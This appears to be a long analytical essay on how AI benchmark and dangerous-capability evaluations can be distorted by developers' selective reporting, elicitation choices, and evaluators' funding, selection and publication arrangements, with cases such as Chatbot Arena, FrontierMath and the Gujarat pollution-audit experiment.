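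The choice of benchmarks can change how capable a model appears. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had reported, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's benchmarks it was about eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, so misreporting probably doesn't explain the gap.

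The model did worse on some tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI benchmark in which models rewrite software in a different programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 60%. DeepSeek may have picked flattering benchmarks. It may also have trained the model with well-known public benchmarks in mind, which would raise those scores without helping on an unpublished test. CAISI may also have a conflict of interest, because it is part of the US government, which wants American companies to lead in AI.

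Models perform unevenly across benchmarks, so even a developer with no wish to mislead has to choose which results to emphasize. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, took first place on a benchmark in which people vote on web interface code. On the hardest problems in FrontierMath, an expert-level mathematics benchmark, Kimi K3 scored about 39%, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close to 90%. A launch announcement could accurately lead with either result.

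There is also some evidence that developers don't generally pick flattering benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared estimates of models' abilities based on nine benchmarks that leading developers had reported with estimates based on ten that they hadn't. It found no statistically significant evidence that developers were optimising for benchmarks or reporting them strategically. But the analysis could easily miss a developer that left out only its own bad results, because it counted a benchmark as reported if any leading developer had published a score on it even once.

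### Running the model and its rivals

The effort testers put into elicitation can decide which model appears better. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) describes how Google compared its Gemini Ultra with OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. Gemini Ultra scored 90.04% with a method in which the model reasons through each question many times and gives the majority answer if enough attempts agree. GPT-4's reported score of 86.4% came from ordinary prompting with five worked examples. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with ordinary prompting, which would have ranked it below GPT-4.

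Using a good prompt is reasonable in itself. CAISI ran its mathematics benchmarks with a prompt supplied by Z.ai, which customers can also use, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. A comparison between models becomes biased when a developer optimizes the prompt for its own model but gives rival models a generic one.

A developer testing its own model for dangerous abilities has a reason to stop testing early, and the number of attempts alone can change the conclusion. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once. A tester who allowed only one attempt would probably have concluded that the model couldn't complete the attack.

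*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, raises a related concern about Anthropic. The company had noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with those of METR, a nonprofit evaluator. The blogger assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was weaker and thought the company should explain the difference. The post adds that outside evaluations sometimes suggest stronger abilities than the companies' own tests do. One would expect this if developers stopped early, but it doesn't show how often they do.

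Safety scores also depend on the software around the model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) covers six models in four set-ups, with 60,112 scored observations on four safety benchmarks. One set-up, which splits a job into parts and combines the answers, shifted measured safety by 7.3 percentage points. A developer could report results only from the set-up in which its model looks safest, even if customers mostly use another.

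A further problem is how developers get scores for rival models. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Developers reran the rival models under a single set-up in only eight of the reports, and copied some or all of the rivals' scores from elsewhere in 22. If readers can't tell which scores were copied, they may mistake a difference in testing methods for a difference between models.

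A developer that reruns rival models itself has control over how well they do. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists this as a pitfall, along with the freedom to choose which rivals to include. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* reports that Moonshot tested Kimi K3 with one of three agent systems (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), depending on the benchmark. The blogger thezvi adds in *On Kimi K3* that K3 ran at maximum effort and typically used far more text than its rivals do in similar tests. A customer paying for that text might rank the models differently.

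### Setting the threshold

In the hacking example, the model passes if it solves six of the forty tasks, because the limit is seven. Passing is reassuring only if the developer set the limit before seeing the score. Otherwise, the developer may have chosen seven because the model had solved six.

*MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for documenting evaluations in high-stakes fields, asks evaluators to set minimum scores in advance for this reason. The paper's own worked example did not do this, and the card records the omission. If the minimum had been 0.80 for every quality graded, the paper's system would have failed on two.

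Setting a limit is harder when the conclusion rests on expert judgement about several tests, as it often does for chemical and biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found large differences in how developers report such tests. It recommends that developers publish beforehand at least some examples of results that would signal a substantial increase in risk. This would leave room for judgement but make it harder for a developer to explain away a bad result.

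### Reporting one run out of many

The best-documented example of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site rates each model on its wins and losses, adjusting for how strong its opponents were.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on two million of these contests and found that the site let a few companies test many variants of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. It identified 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and ten from Google in the same period. It found none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for image tasks.

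Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. Each score is the variant's true level plus a random error, and the highest score usually belongs to a variant with a lucky error. If *N* variants have the same true level, the expected value of the best score is:

true level + *c* × standard error

The standard error is the typical size of the random error. The multiplier *c* is the average value of the largest of *N* random draws from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1).

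| Variants tested | Multiplier *c* | Expected inflation if the standard error is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 points |

With 27 variants, the best score is expected to be about 2.0 standard errors too high. This assumes that the errors are independent and normally distributed with the same standard error, and that the developer publishes the highest score without retesting that variant. If the variants differ in ability, part of the winner's lead is real, but its score will still be too high on average. Retesting the winner and publishing only the new score would remove the inflation.

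Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to the real leaderboard without telling the site. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about ±20 points. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error is 10 to 11 points and two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. With the same noise, the best of 27 equally good variants would score roughly 20 points too high.

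Nobody outside Meta and the leaderboard appears to know how much Meta gained, because the scores of its private variants weren't published. The paper also simulates variants that differ in quality, but it reports inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise and had its own models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this, and it doesn't affect whether the argument about selection is valid. They recommend that the leaderboard permanently publish every score and limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time.

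A developer can choose among model versions as well as among runs. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has said the Llama 4 team used different models for different benchmarks.

Reporting the lowest of several runs can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. Suppose the coding model has a 20% chance of solving each of the forty hacking tasks on each attempt. It will solve eight on average, which is over the limit of seven, but a single run will still come in under the limit about 29% of the time by chance. If the developer does five runs and reports the lowest score, that score will be under the limit about 81% of the time and will average about five solved tasks.

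Selection can also happen gradually, when developers repeatedly change a system and keep whatever raises its test score. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes 24 studies of self-improving AI in which gains on the score used during development carried over only partly, or not at all, to a separate test. In seven of them, gains on the separate test disappeared in later rounds or failed to replicate. These studies were chosen because they showed such a gap, so they can't be used to estimate how common it is. Most studies in the wider review didn't report both scores in a form that would reveal a gap.

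### Wording the conclusion

Accurate scores can still support an exaggerated claim. Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks and placed its capability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI thought the claim about open-source models was probably right. But GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, which makes the comparison with Claude doubtful as a claim about programming in general.

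When developers exaggerate their results on dangerous abilities, they are more likely to do so in a reassuring direction, as Merck did in explaining the heart attacks in the VIGOR trial. If the coding model solves six hacking tasks, the developer might write that it gives attackers little help. Whether that's true depends on which six it solved, how much it helps a human working alongside it, and how closely the tasks resemble real attacks. The AI Lab Watch post says companies often don't explain how they interpret their results or what would change their minds. Without that explanation, a rater can assess the score but can't tell whether it supports the developer's claim.

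### Whether outsiders get the same scores

If developers regularly inflated their scores, independent testers should get lower ones. In an early comparison in 2024, Mai and Liang ran 25 models on MMLU with standardised prompts in HELM, an open evaluation framework, and published every prompt and answer. The scores they got ranged from 5.0 points below the developers' own to 1.8 points above.

All eight closed models, whose weights outsiders can't download, scored lower on HELM than their developers had reported, by an average of 3.1 points. The 17 open-weight models scored an average of 0.5 points higher than reported. The pattern suggests that the developers whose work is hardest to check inflated their scores, but the prompts could also explain it. HELM required a single letter as the answer, and Claude 3 tended to reply in full sentences until the testers added an instruction. Claude 2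 needed a different prompt format. Five of the eight closed models were versions of Claude. Some scores may also differ because OpenAI and Google had tested internal versions of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 that outsiders couldn't use.

Independent testers also disagree with each other. Google reported 71.8% for Gemini Pro on MMLU, while Mai and Liang got 70.0% and another outside team got 65.22%. The two independent results differ by 4.78 percentage points, and Google's score is 1.8 points above the higher of them, so a gap between a developer's score and a single independent score is weak evidence of bias.

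In October 2024 Anthropic claimed a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The research group Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs, and attributed the gap to different settings. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* later reported that developers' scores on this benchmark match those from independent runs, even though almost everyone uses a different prompt. CAISI reproduced the developers' GPQA Diamond scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

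An outside evaluator also mostly agreed with the developer about Kimi K3. In its own tests, Moonshot found that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but beat every other system it tested. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis then scored K3 at 57 on its overall index, compared with 60 for Fable 5, 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 56 for Claude Opus 4.8.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), the largest collection of results, covers about 102,000 of them on 5,816 models. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark. Where more than one party had, scores differed by over 5% in 7.2% of pairings. In a narrower set of 181 comparisons between organisations, 51.9% differed by that much. These differences don't show who was wrong, and the paper doesn't report whether developers' scores tended to be higher. Developers' scores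 were harder to check, because for 180 pairings with both developer and third-party reports, developers had supplied none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while third parties had supplied 16.6% of them.

These comparisons suggest that a developer's score on a well-known benchmark is usually close to what an outsider would get with similar settings. The DeepSeek case suggests that distortion comes more from which results the developer publishes than from the scores themselves. This resembles drug research, where company-funded trials were mostly sound but the published collection of them was not. However, nearly all of this evidence concerns useful abilities, and few tests have checked whether developers' scores for dangerous abilities are too low. Z.ai published no hacking score for CAISI to check, and outsiders can seldom repeat a developer's private tests on the same unreleased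 model.

### The case for developers' own tests

Developers have good reason to do much of the testing themselves. They can start months before release, compare many checkpoints, switch off safeguards and fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities. They also know which settings make it perform best. For both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, CAISI used settings the developers recommended. CAISI also warns that its scores on one popular coding benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, software and computing budgets. Self-testing can therefore reduce the error from failing to bring out a model's full abilities, while adding error from the developer's incentives.

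Reuel and colleagues point out that outsiders can't establish where training data came from, what a model cost or how its developer treated content moderators unless the developer discloses it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, want continuing investment in capability testing to go to bodies outside the leading laboratories, but think the laboratories are best placed to track how far AI is automating their own research. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* accepts that a developer's internal testing can sometimes be enough for low-risk uses.

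Developers also publish unfavourable results. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 came first in only about seven of 35 tests. This counts in Moonshot's favour, but only to a limited extent, because K3 still beat most of its rivals and anyone with access to the model could have exposed a false claim. A developer takes a bigger risk when it publishes a high hacking score that delays its own launch, especially if no outsider could have discovered the result. Publishing it would be good evidence that the developer hadn't suppressed that score, but much weaker evidence about the other tests in the same system card.

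## Who pays and chooses the outside evaluators

With an outside evaluator, the test is no longer run by people who have a launch date to meet. But the evaluator still needs money to pay its staff and access to the model, and the developer can often supply or withhold both. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, the developer controls the terms even when the evaluator has other funding.

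### How an evaluator comes to depend on a developer

The most obvious way a developer can influence an evaluator is by paying it. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many evaluators are small, so they can easily come to rely on regular contracts from one AI company. The prospect of another contract may influence an evaluator more than the fee it has already received. Suppose an evaluator has a 90% chance of winning another contract after each job, so it can expect nine more on average. If a harsh report cuts its chance of the next contract to 60%, and the chance then returns to 90%, the expected number falls to six. A harsh report therefore loses the evaluator three contracts on average, even if nobody at the developer asks for leniency.

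An evaluator may earn more from selling a developer other services than from the evaluation. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, also earned millions in consulting fees from it. Koivula and Tlaie write that Arthur Andersen ignored signs of fraud. Consulting firms have now entered AI evaluation, and Anthropic has partnered with one of the largest, Accenture, on a full-service evaluation practice. A rater judging a test by such a firm would need to know what else the firm sells to the developer.

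Evaluators may also own shares. Technical staff often come from AI companies and may hold stock that they can't sell for some time. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, covers this problem in its rules on equity. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, the research group invests part of its money in semiconductor and AI stocks within a diversified portfolio. This gives it an interest in the industry's growth, but little interest in which models perform best.

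Some evaluators will later want jobs at the companies they assess, where the pay is tempting. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies was one reason METR's recruiting depended on its fundraising.

In-kind support is easier to overlook than money. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" from them (tokens are the units of text that developers charge for) for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Barnes wrote that several companies provided free access even when METR wasn't evaluating a particular model. Recipients can put a dollar value on such gifts. In its *Financial Transparency*, MATS, a research training programme, values OpenAI's 2026 donation of ChatGPT Pro and Codex access at $120,000.

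Finally, a developer can stop giving an evaluator access. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, risk reports and internal monitoring. Anthropic paid for none of them, but METR could not have done most of this work without the company's cooperation. Even an unpaid evaluator can therefore worry about losing future work, as a paid one does.

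### Paying and choosing are separate

A developer can influence a result through its choice of evaluator even if it pays no one, so a rater who asks only about payment would miss this influence. Suppose five honest evaluators would test the coding model on its forty hacking tasks and find that it solves 4, 6, 7, 9 and 11 of them, because some are better at elicitation than others. The developer doesn't know these numbers in advance, but it knows which evaluators usually find less. If it gives access only to the first, the published score will be four, well below the limit of seven, while the average of all five would have been 7.4, which is over the limit.

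A company can pay for a review without choosing the reviewer. For example, Britain's financial regulator can require a firm to be reviewed by a "skilled person". The firm always pays, but the regulator may appoint the reviewer itself.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer commissions a test | Developer | Developer |
| METR reviews a developer's risk report | METR's donors | METR and the developer, by agreement |
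| "Skilled person" review of a British financial firm | The firm | The firm or the regulator |
| Proposed pooled fund for AI evaluations | Developers jointly | The fund |
| Test of a released model through public access | Evaluator or its funders | Evaluator |

Credit rating shows what can happen when a company both pays and chooses its evaluator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages. If a regulator had assigned the agencies, a strict agency would not have lost the work to a lenient one, even if the banks still paid.

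### FrontierMath

The best-known dispute about funding in AI evaluation concerns FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI created with more than 60 mathematicians. After the investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot, Epoch approached several potential funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it would get only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

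Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming OpenAI. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the mathematicians who wrote the problems signed confidentiality agreements and had instructions not to discuss the problems by email or put them into online editors. The post suggests that most of them expected the problems to stay private, with only Epoch running the test. Epoch had told some of them, but not all, that an AI company was paying, and it hadn't said which one.

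On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and a FrontierMath score of about 25%, a record according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The fifth version of the FrontierMath paper, released the same day, thanked OpenAI for its support, though the first four versions hadn't mentioned the company. Epoch did not confirm that OpenAI had access to problems and solutions until January 2025, after the LessWrong post.

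Epoch's explanations of the secrecy differ. In reply to the post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said the contract had "specifically prevented" the group from disclosing the funding source and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch later said it had needed permission to name OpenAI publicly but could have told contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both accounts could be true if the contract barred Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's name and data access but not the industry sponsorship. Besiroglu called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch should have pushed harder for better terms.

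OpenAI had agreed not to train on the FrontierMath problems, but only verbally. Several commenters thought this missed the larger danger, because a company with the problems and answers can test many small models and checkpoints on them and keep whatever raises the score, without training on the problems. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3, and there appears to be no public evidence that it did.

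A holdout set of unseen problems could have tested whether access had helped, but it wasn't ready when OpenAI announced its score. Besiroglu wrote about the set as if it already existed, while Epoch's lead mathematician said the team was still developing it. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would own and see even the 50 holdout problems. He wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. Withholding the solutions offers only limited protection, because a developer that has the problems can hire mathematicians to solve them.

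OpenAI ran the test itself, so Epoch could not have marked its answers leniently. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was genuine but said that the group couldn't vouch for it yet. Epoch later got a much lower score from a different version of o3. OpenAI's money had bought it access to most of the test, which no rival got. A risk-of-bias question about pressure on the evaluator would miss this, so a rater also needs to ask who owned the test and who could see it.

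Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose such agreements to the public. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Disclosure has improved, but access remains unequal, and this may matter in small ways too. In June 2026 Epoch corrected or removed 42% of the problems because of errors, and a developer that can see the answers is better placed than its rivals to notice when a wrong one lowers its model's score.

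Epoch AI chose different terms for a newer benchmark of unsolved problems. According to the benchmark's *FrontierMath* page, any company can pay to use the programs that check solutions, and Epoch commits to granting access uniformly and never exclusively.

### What evaluators accept from developers

Epoch gets most of its money from grants and donations, but it also works for developers. It lists engagements with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and leaves out some worth less than $30,000. The list doesn't give prices for the developers' contracts, so readers can't work out how much of Epoch's income comes from any one developer. When Epoch considers a partner, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish.

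Epoch's 2026 work for Google DeepMind shows how an evaluator can limit a client's influence. *AI co-mathematician* (2026), Google's paper on a system of AI agents for mathematical research, reports that Epoch's staff entered the FrontierMath problems and collected the answers themselves, and that the system's developers could see neither the problems nor the system's work on them. This procedure addresses the main worry about o3's score. The system solved 23 of 48 problems in the hardest tier, a record, but the comparison with other models was unequal because Google's system could use unlimited tokens, while Epoch's standard test stops a model at one million.

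METR has the stricter payment policy. Its funding comes from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. Barnes had written that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, provided that they weren't senior decision-makers and that such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It also promises to disclose in its assessments any conflict of interest it can't remove.

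METR has criticised Anthropic despite depending on it for access. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support the company's claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. One critical review doesn't rule out softer judgements elsewhere, but an evaluator afraid of losing access would probably not have published it.

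Government institutes such as CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute are publicly funded, so they don't depend on contracts from developers, but they still need a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model.

Developers decide who gets the closest access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of outside evaluator at Anthropic. Only METR is at the top level, and METR's researchers at Anthropic have company laptops and office space. There is no settled answer on who should pay for such work in the long run. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC that "to a degree, the problem, as always, is money," in an article that Formosa Deportiva republished as *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

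### An experiment with pollution auditors

No experiment appears to have tested whether the results of AI evaluations change with who pays and chooses the evaluators. The closest causal evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to get yearly pollution audits from private auditors whom they chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year trial of a different system there.

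The trial covered 473 plants. The researchers picked 233 of them at random and changed several things together. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants kept the old system. The researchers also took independent measurements at those plants, so they could compare the auditors' reports with actual chimney emissions.

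Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), but according to the independent measurements, 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

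This is strong evidence that auditors report more truthfully when the company they audit no longer controls their work and pay, but it doesn't show which change mattered most. Random assignment might have achieved much less without the repeat measurements, and a central pool might have achieved almost nothing if plants could choose their auditors.

The size of the effect in Gujarat is also hard to apply to AI evaluation, because AI evaluation differs from pollution auditing. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors, while only a few companies build the most advanced AI models and few organisations can test them. A technician can check a pollution audit by returning to the chimney and taking a comparable reading, but if a second team gets a higher hacking score from an AI model, the first team may have been lenient or the second may have been better at eliciting the model's abilities.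 Many of the Gujarat auditors also seem to have reported readings they knew were false. An AI evaluator with a public reputation and saved logs would take a bigger risk by inventing a score, so its bias is more likely to come from judgement calls.

### Bias without dishonesty

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2006) proposes "moral seduction" as an explanation of how honest professionals come to make judgement calls in a client's favour. For example, an accountant who depends on a client faces an ambiguous entry in its books. She would prefer the client to be right, so she notices the arguments on its side sooner, examines them less critically, and approves the entry in good faith. The next year the client stretches the same treatment a little further, and objecting would mean admitting that she was wrong before. After several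 years she may have approved accounts that she would have rejected at the start, without ever deciding to be dishonest.

An AI evaluator faces similar ambiguities. Suppose the coding model finds the flaw in a seventh practice network, but its connection fails before it can break in. The evaluator decides not to count this, so the score stays at six, and then applies the same rule to the next model for consistency. Each decision is defensible, and together they keep the score below the limit. Evaluators who share an office with the developer's staff may find it even easier to see the developer's point of view.

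If this account is right, penalties for fraud won't remove much of the bias, because they deter only people who know they are doing wrong. An evaluator's sincere statement that the client had no influence is also weak evidence. A rater would learn more by checking whether the evaluator wrote its scoring rules before seeing the answers, and whether the people applying them knew which company's model they were marking. But Moore and colleagues were writing about financial auditors, and nobody seems to have measured how strongly the same process affects people who test AI.

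### Interests on the other side

Evaluators can also have reasons to find danger. METR's stated mission is to publish evidence about what advanced AI can do and the risks it poses, so that the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Journalists, and donors who give because they fear AI, may be more impressed by a frightening result than by a dull one. This could lead an evaluator to make well-meant judgement calls that raise a hacking score, just as being paid by a developer could lead it to make calls that lower the score. A rater can't assume that the two pressures cancel out when an evaluator faces both, because nobody knows their relative strength.

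Philanthropists who fund evaluators may also have financial ties to a developer. The writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR ultimately relies on Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who put a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the allegation, which Protos had not checked. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. METR's list of donors includes neither his foundation (Good Ventures) nor Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that Bass also linked to the shares, but the list is incomplete.

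Epoch has taken about $48 million from Coefficient Giving since 2022. Coefficient's chief executive has said that the Anthropic shares didn't go to Coefficient. Even when a donor holds a developer's shares, a donation can bias a score less directly than a fee can, because the donor would have to care about the particular result and the evaluator would have to know or guess this.

People in the field also know each other. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that some of its main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with many supporters in AI safety. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, has criticised METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic. Evaluators may be gentle with former colleagues,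 or harsh on a company they left on bad terms.

It would be difficult to turn beliefs and friendships into a rating. In a 2016 article on medical research, Bero and Grundy argued that nonfinancial interests are not conflicts of interest, and worried that treating every conviction as one would distract from financial conflicts. Every competent evaluator has opinions about AI, so a tool that penalised opinions would penalise everyone. A current job offer from the developer, or a spouse who works there, is specific enough to record. For an evaluator's general outlook, a rater can instead check the work itself, including whether the scoring rules were written in advance. Such rules constrain evaluators equally, whether they hope for an alarming result or a reassuring one.

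### Pooled funds and random assignment

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. A contribution of 0.05% of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI would be roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the largest companies. Evaluators would rotate after a set period so that they don't grow too close to one company. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the fund and an independent nonprofit to run it.

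A voluntary fund is easier to start, but its members can leave. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has this weakness. Meta can't take back the $130 million it put into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board can't continue indefinitely unless Meta adds more. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* therefore proposes a fund that companies must pay into by law. Some of the paper's authors belong to organisations that are involved in AI evaluation and might benefit from such a fund.

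In that design, evaluators would bid for work by submitting a plan, and a committee with fixed terms would choose among them. A company could object to an evaluator for a documented conflict or a lack of the right skills, but it couldn't pick a replacement. An evaluator's pay would depend on whether it had followed its plan, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block them. These tests are the closest equivalent to the technicians in Gujarat, and the experiment suggests that dropping them to save money would be a mistake.

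Pure random assignment would work less well for AI. A draw might send a biological weapons test to specialists in hacking. If only two organisations can do the work, random assignment offers little variety, and a developer can learn what to expect from each. It seems more sensible to select evaluators for skill first, then draw at random or rotate among those who qualify. With rotation, though, each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning.

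A fund would also leave the developer in control of the model, so an evaluator with guaranteed pay and a random assignment can still get a slow connection and three days to do the work. Most evaluators currently have no such fund, so a rating tool that treated every other arrangement as high risk would give nearly all evaluations the same rating.

### What a report needs to disclose

To judge payment and selection, a rater needs facts that many evaluation reports could state in half a page:

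- who paid for the evaluation, and roughly what share of the evaluator's yearly income comes from that source
- the estimated value of free tokens, computing credits and other support in kind
- who chose the evaluator, whether the developer approached others first, and who can end the arrangement
- other work the evaluator does for the developer or its competitors
- shares held by the organisation or by staff who worked on the test, and recent or agreed jobs at the developer
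- whether any payment or future work depended on the result
- who owns the test, and which developers could see the problems or answers beforehand

The share of income is more useful than the amount. A fee of $200,000 is a minor contract for a large consulting firm but could keep a four-person nonprofit open for months. The second and third items matter most for evaluators that take no fees, because an organisation can truthfully say it received no payment and still depend on a developer for all its access to unreleased models.

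Raters should record a missing disclosure statement as "no information" rather than assume there was nothing to disclose. In November 2024 the FrontierMath paper named no AI company as a funder, so a rater could easily have concluded that none was involved. One commenter on the LessWrong post suggested asking Epoch directly whether it had undisclosed funders and letting it answer yes, no or "can't reply". With the third answer, an evaluator could reveal that it was bound by a confidentiality clause without breaking it.

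## Who controls what outside evaluators may publish

An evaluator with secure funding can still need the developer's permission to publish. Suppose an outside team tests the coding model before its launch and finds that it solves nine of the forty hacking tasks, above the limit of seven. The contract the team signed before it started largely determines whether anyone else learns of the result.

### Seven degrees of control

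Developers' contractual rights over publication range from a complete ban to nothing at all. The table lists them from strongest to weakest.

| Developer's right | What readers could lose | Could a reader tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban publication | The whole result | No, unless someone announced the test |
| Approve the text | Any finding, or the whole report if the two sides can't agree | Only if the report describes the clause |
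| Approve every non-public fact | Scores, transcripts and other evidence | Only if the evaluator may disclose redactions |
| Redact security details and trade secrets | Some of the evidence | Usually, if the report marks the gaps |
| Delay publication | The chance to act on the result before launch | Yes, if the report gives the dates of the test and of publication |
| Comment on a draft | Emphasis and tone | Rarely |
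| None | Nothing under the contract | Yes, if the report says the developer had no such right |

A developer with the right to approve the text could ask the evaluators to change "nine of forty tasks" to "some tasks", or withhold its approval until after the launch. Readers of the reworded report would see no sign that a figure had been removed.

For a released model, a developer's right to approve only non-public facts is often much less restrictive than a right to approve the whole report, because anyone can run the test again. But almost everything an evaluator learns about an unreleased model is non-public, including the score. Without the developer's approval, the evaluator might be free to write that it found the model worrying, but not that the model solved nine tasks or which ones they were.

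Under a narrow right of redaction, the team could publish the nine successes and leave out the steps the model used to break into a particular network. Readers would learn the main result, but other experts would find it harder to check whether each success was real.

Delaying publication can give the developer time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it. But a report published a month after launch is too late to affect the launch, even if its score is accurate, and a delay with no end date has the same effect as a ban. The developer's comments on a draft can also improve a report, because the developer may know that a tool was broken during the test. However, the developer also decides whether to invite the evaluators back, so they may feel pressure to accept its comments.

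The order in the table is therefore only approximate. It also matters whether the evaluator may tell readers what the developer removed. A team that can write "the developer removed the score" leaves its readers better informed than a team that had less removed but may not say so.

### Clauses that readers seldom see

Medical researchers have compared publication clauses with what trial reports say about them. Kasenda, von Elm, You and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, examined the protocols of 647 trials with industry involvement, which six research ethics committees had approved between 2000 and 2003. An agreement about publication was mentioned in 456 protocols. In 393 of these, the company had the right to disapprove or at least review manuscripts, and only 39 placed no constraints on the researchers.

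The researchers could read the agreements behind 268 published trials. For 197 of these trials, the journal article didn't mention the agreement. Another 25 articles suggested the authors had been free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of those trials contained a restriction.

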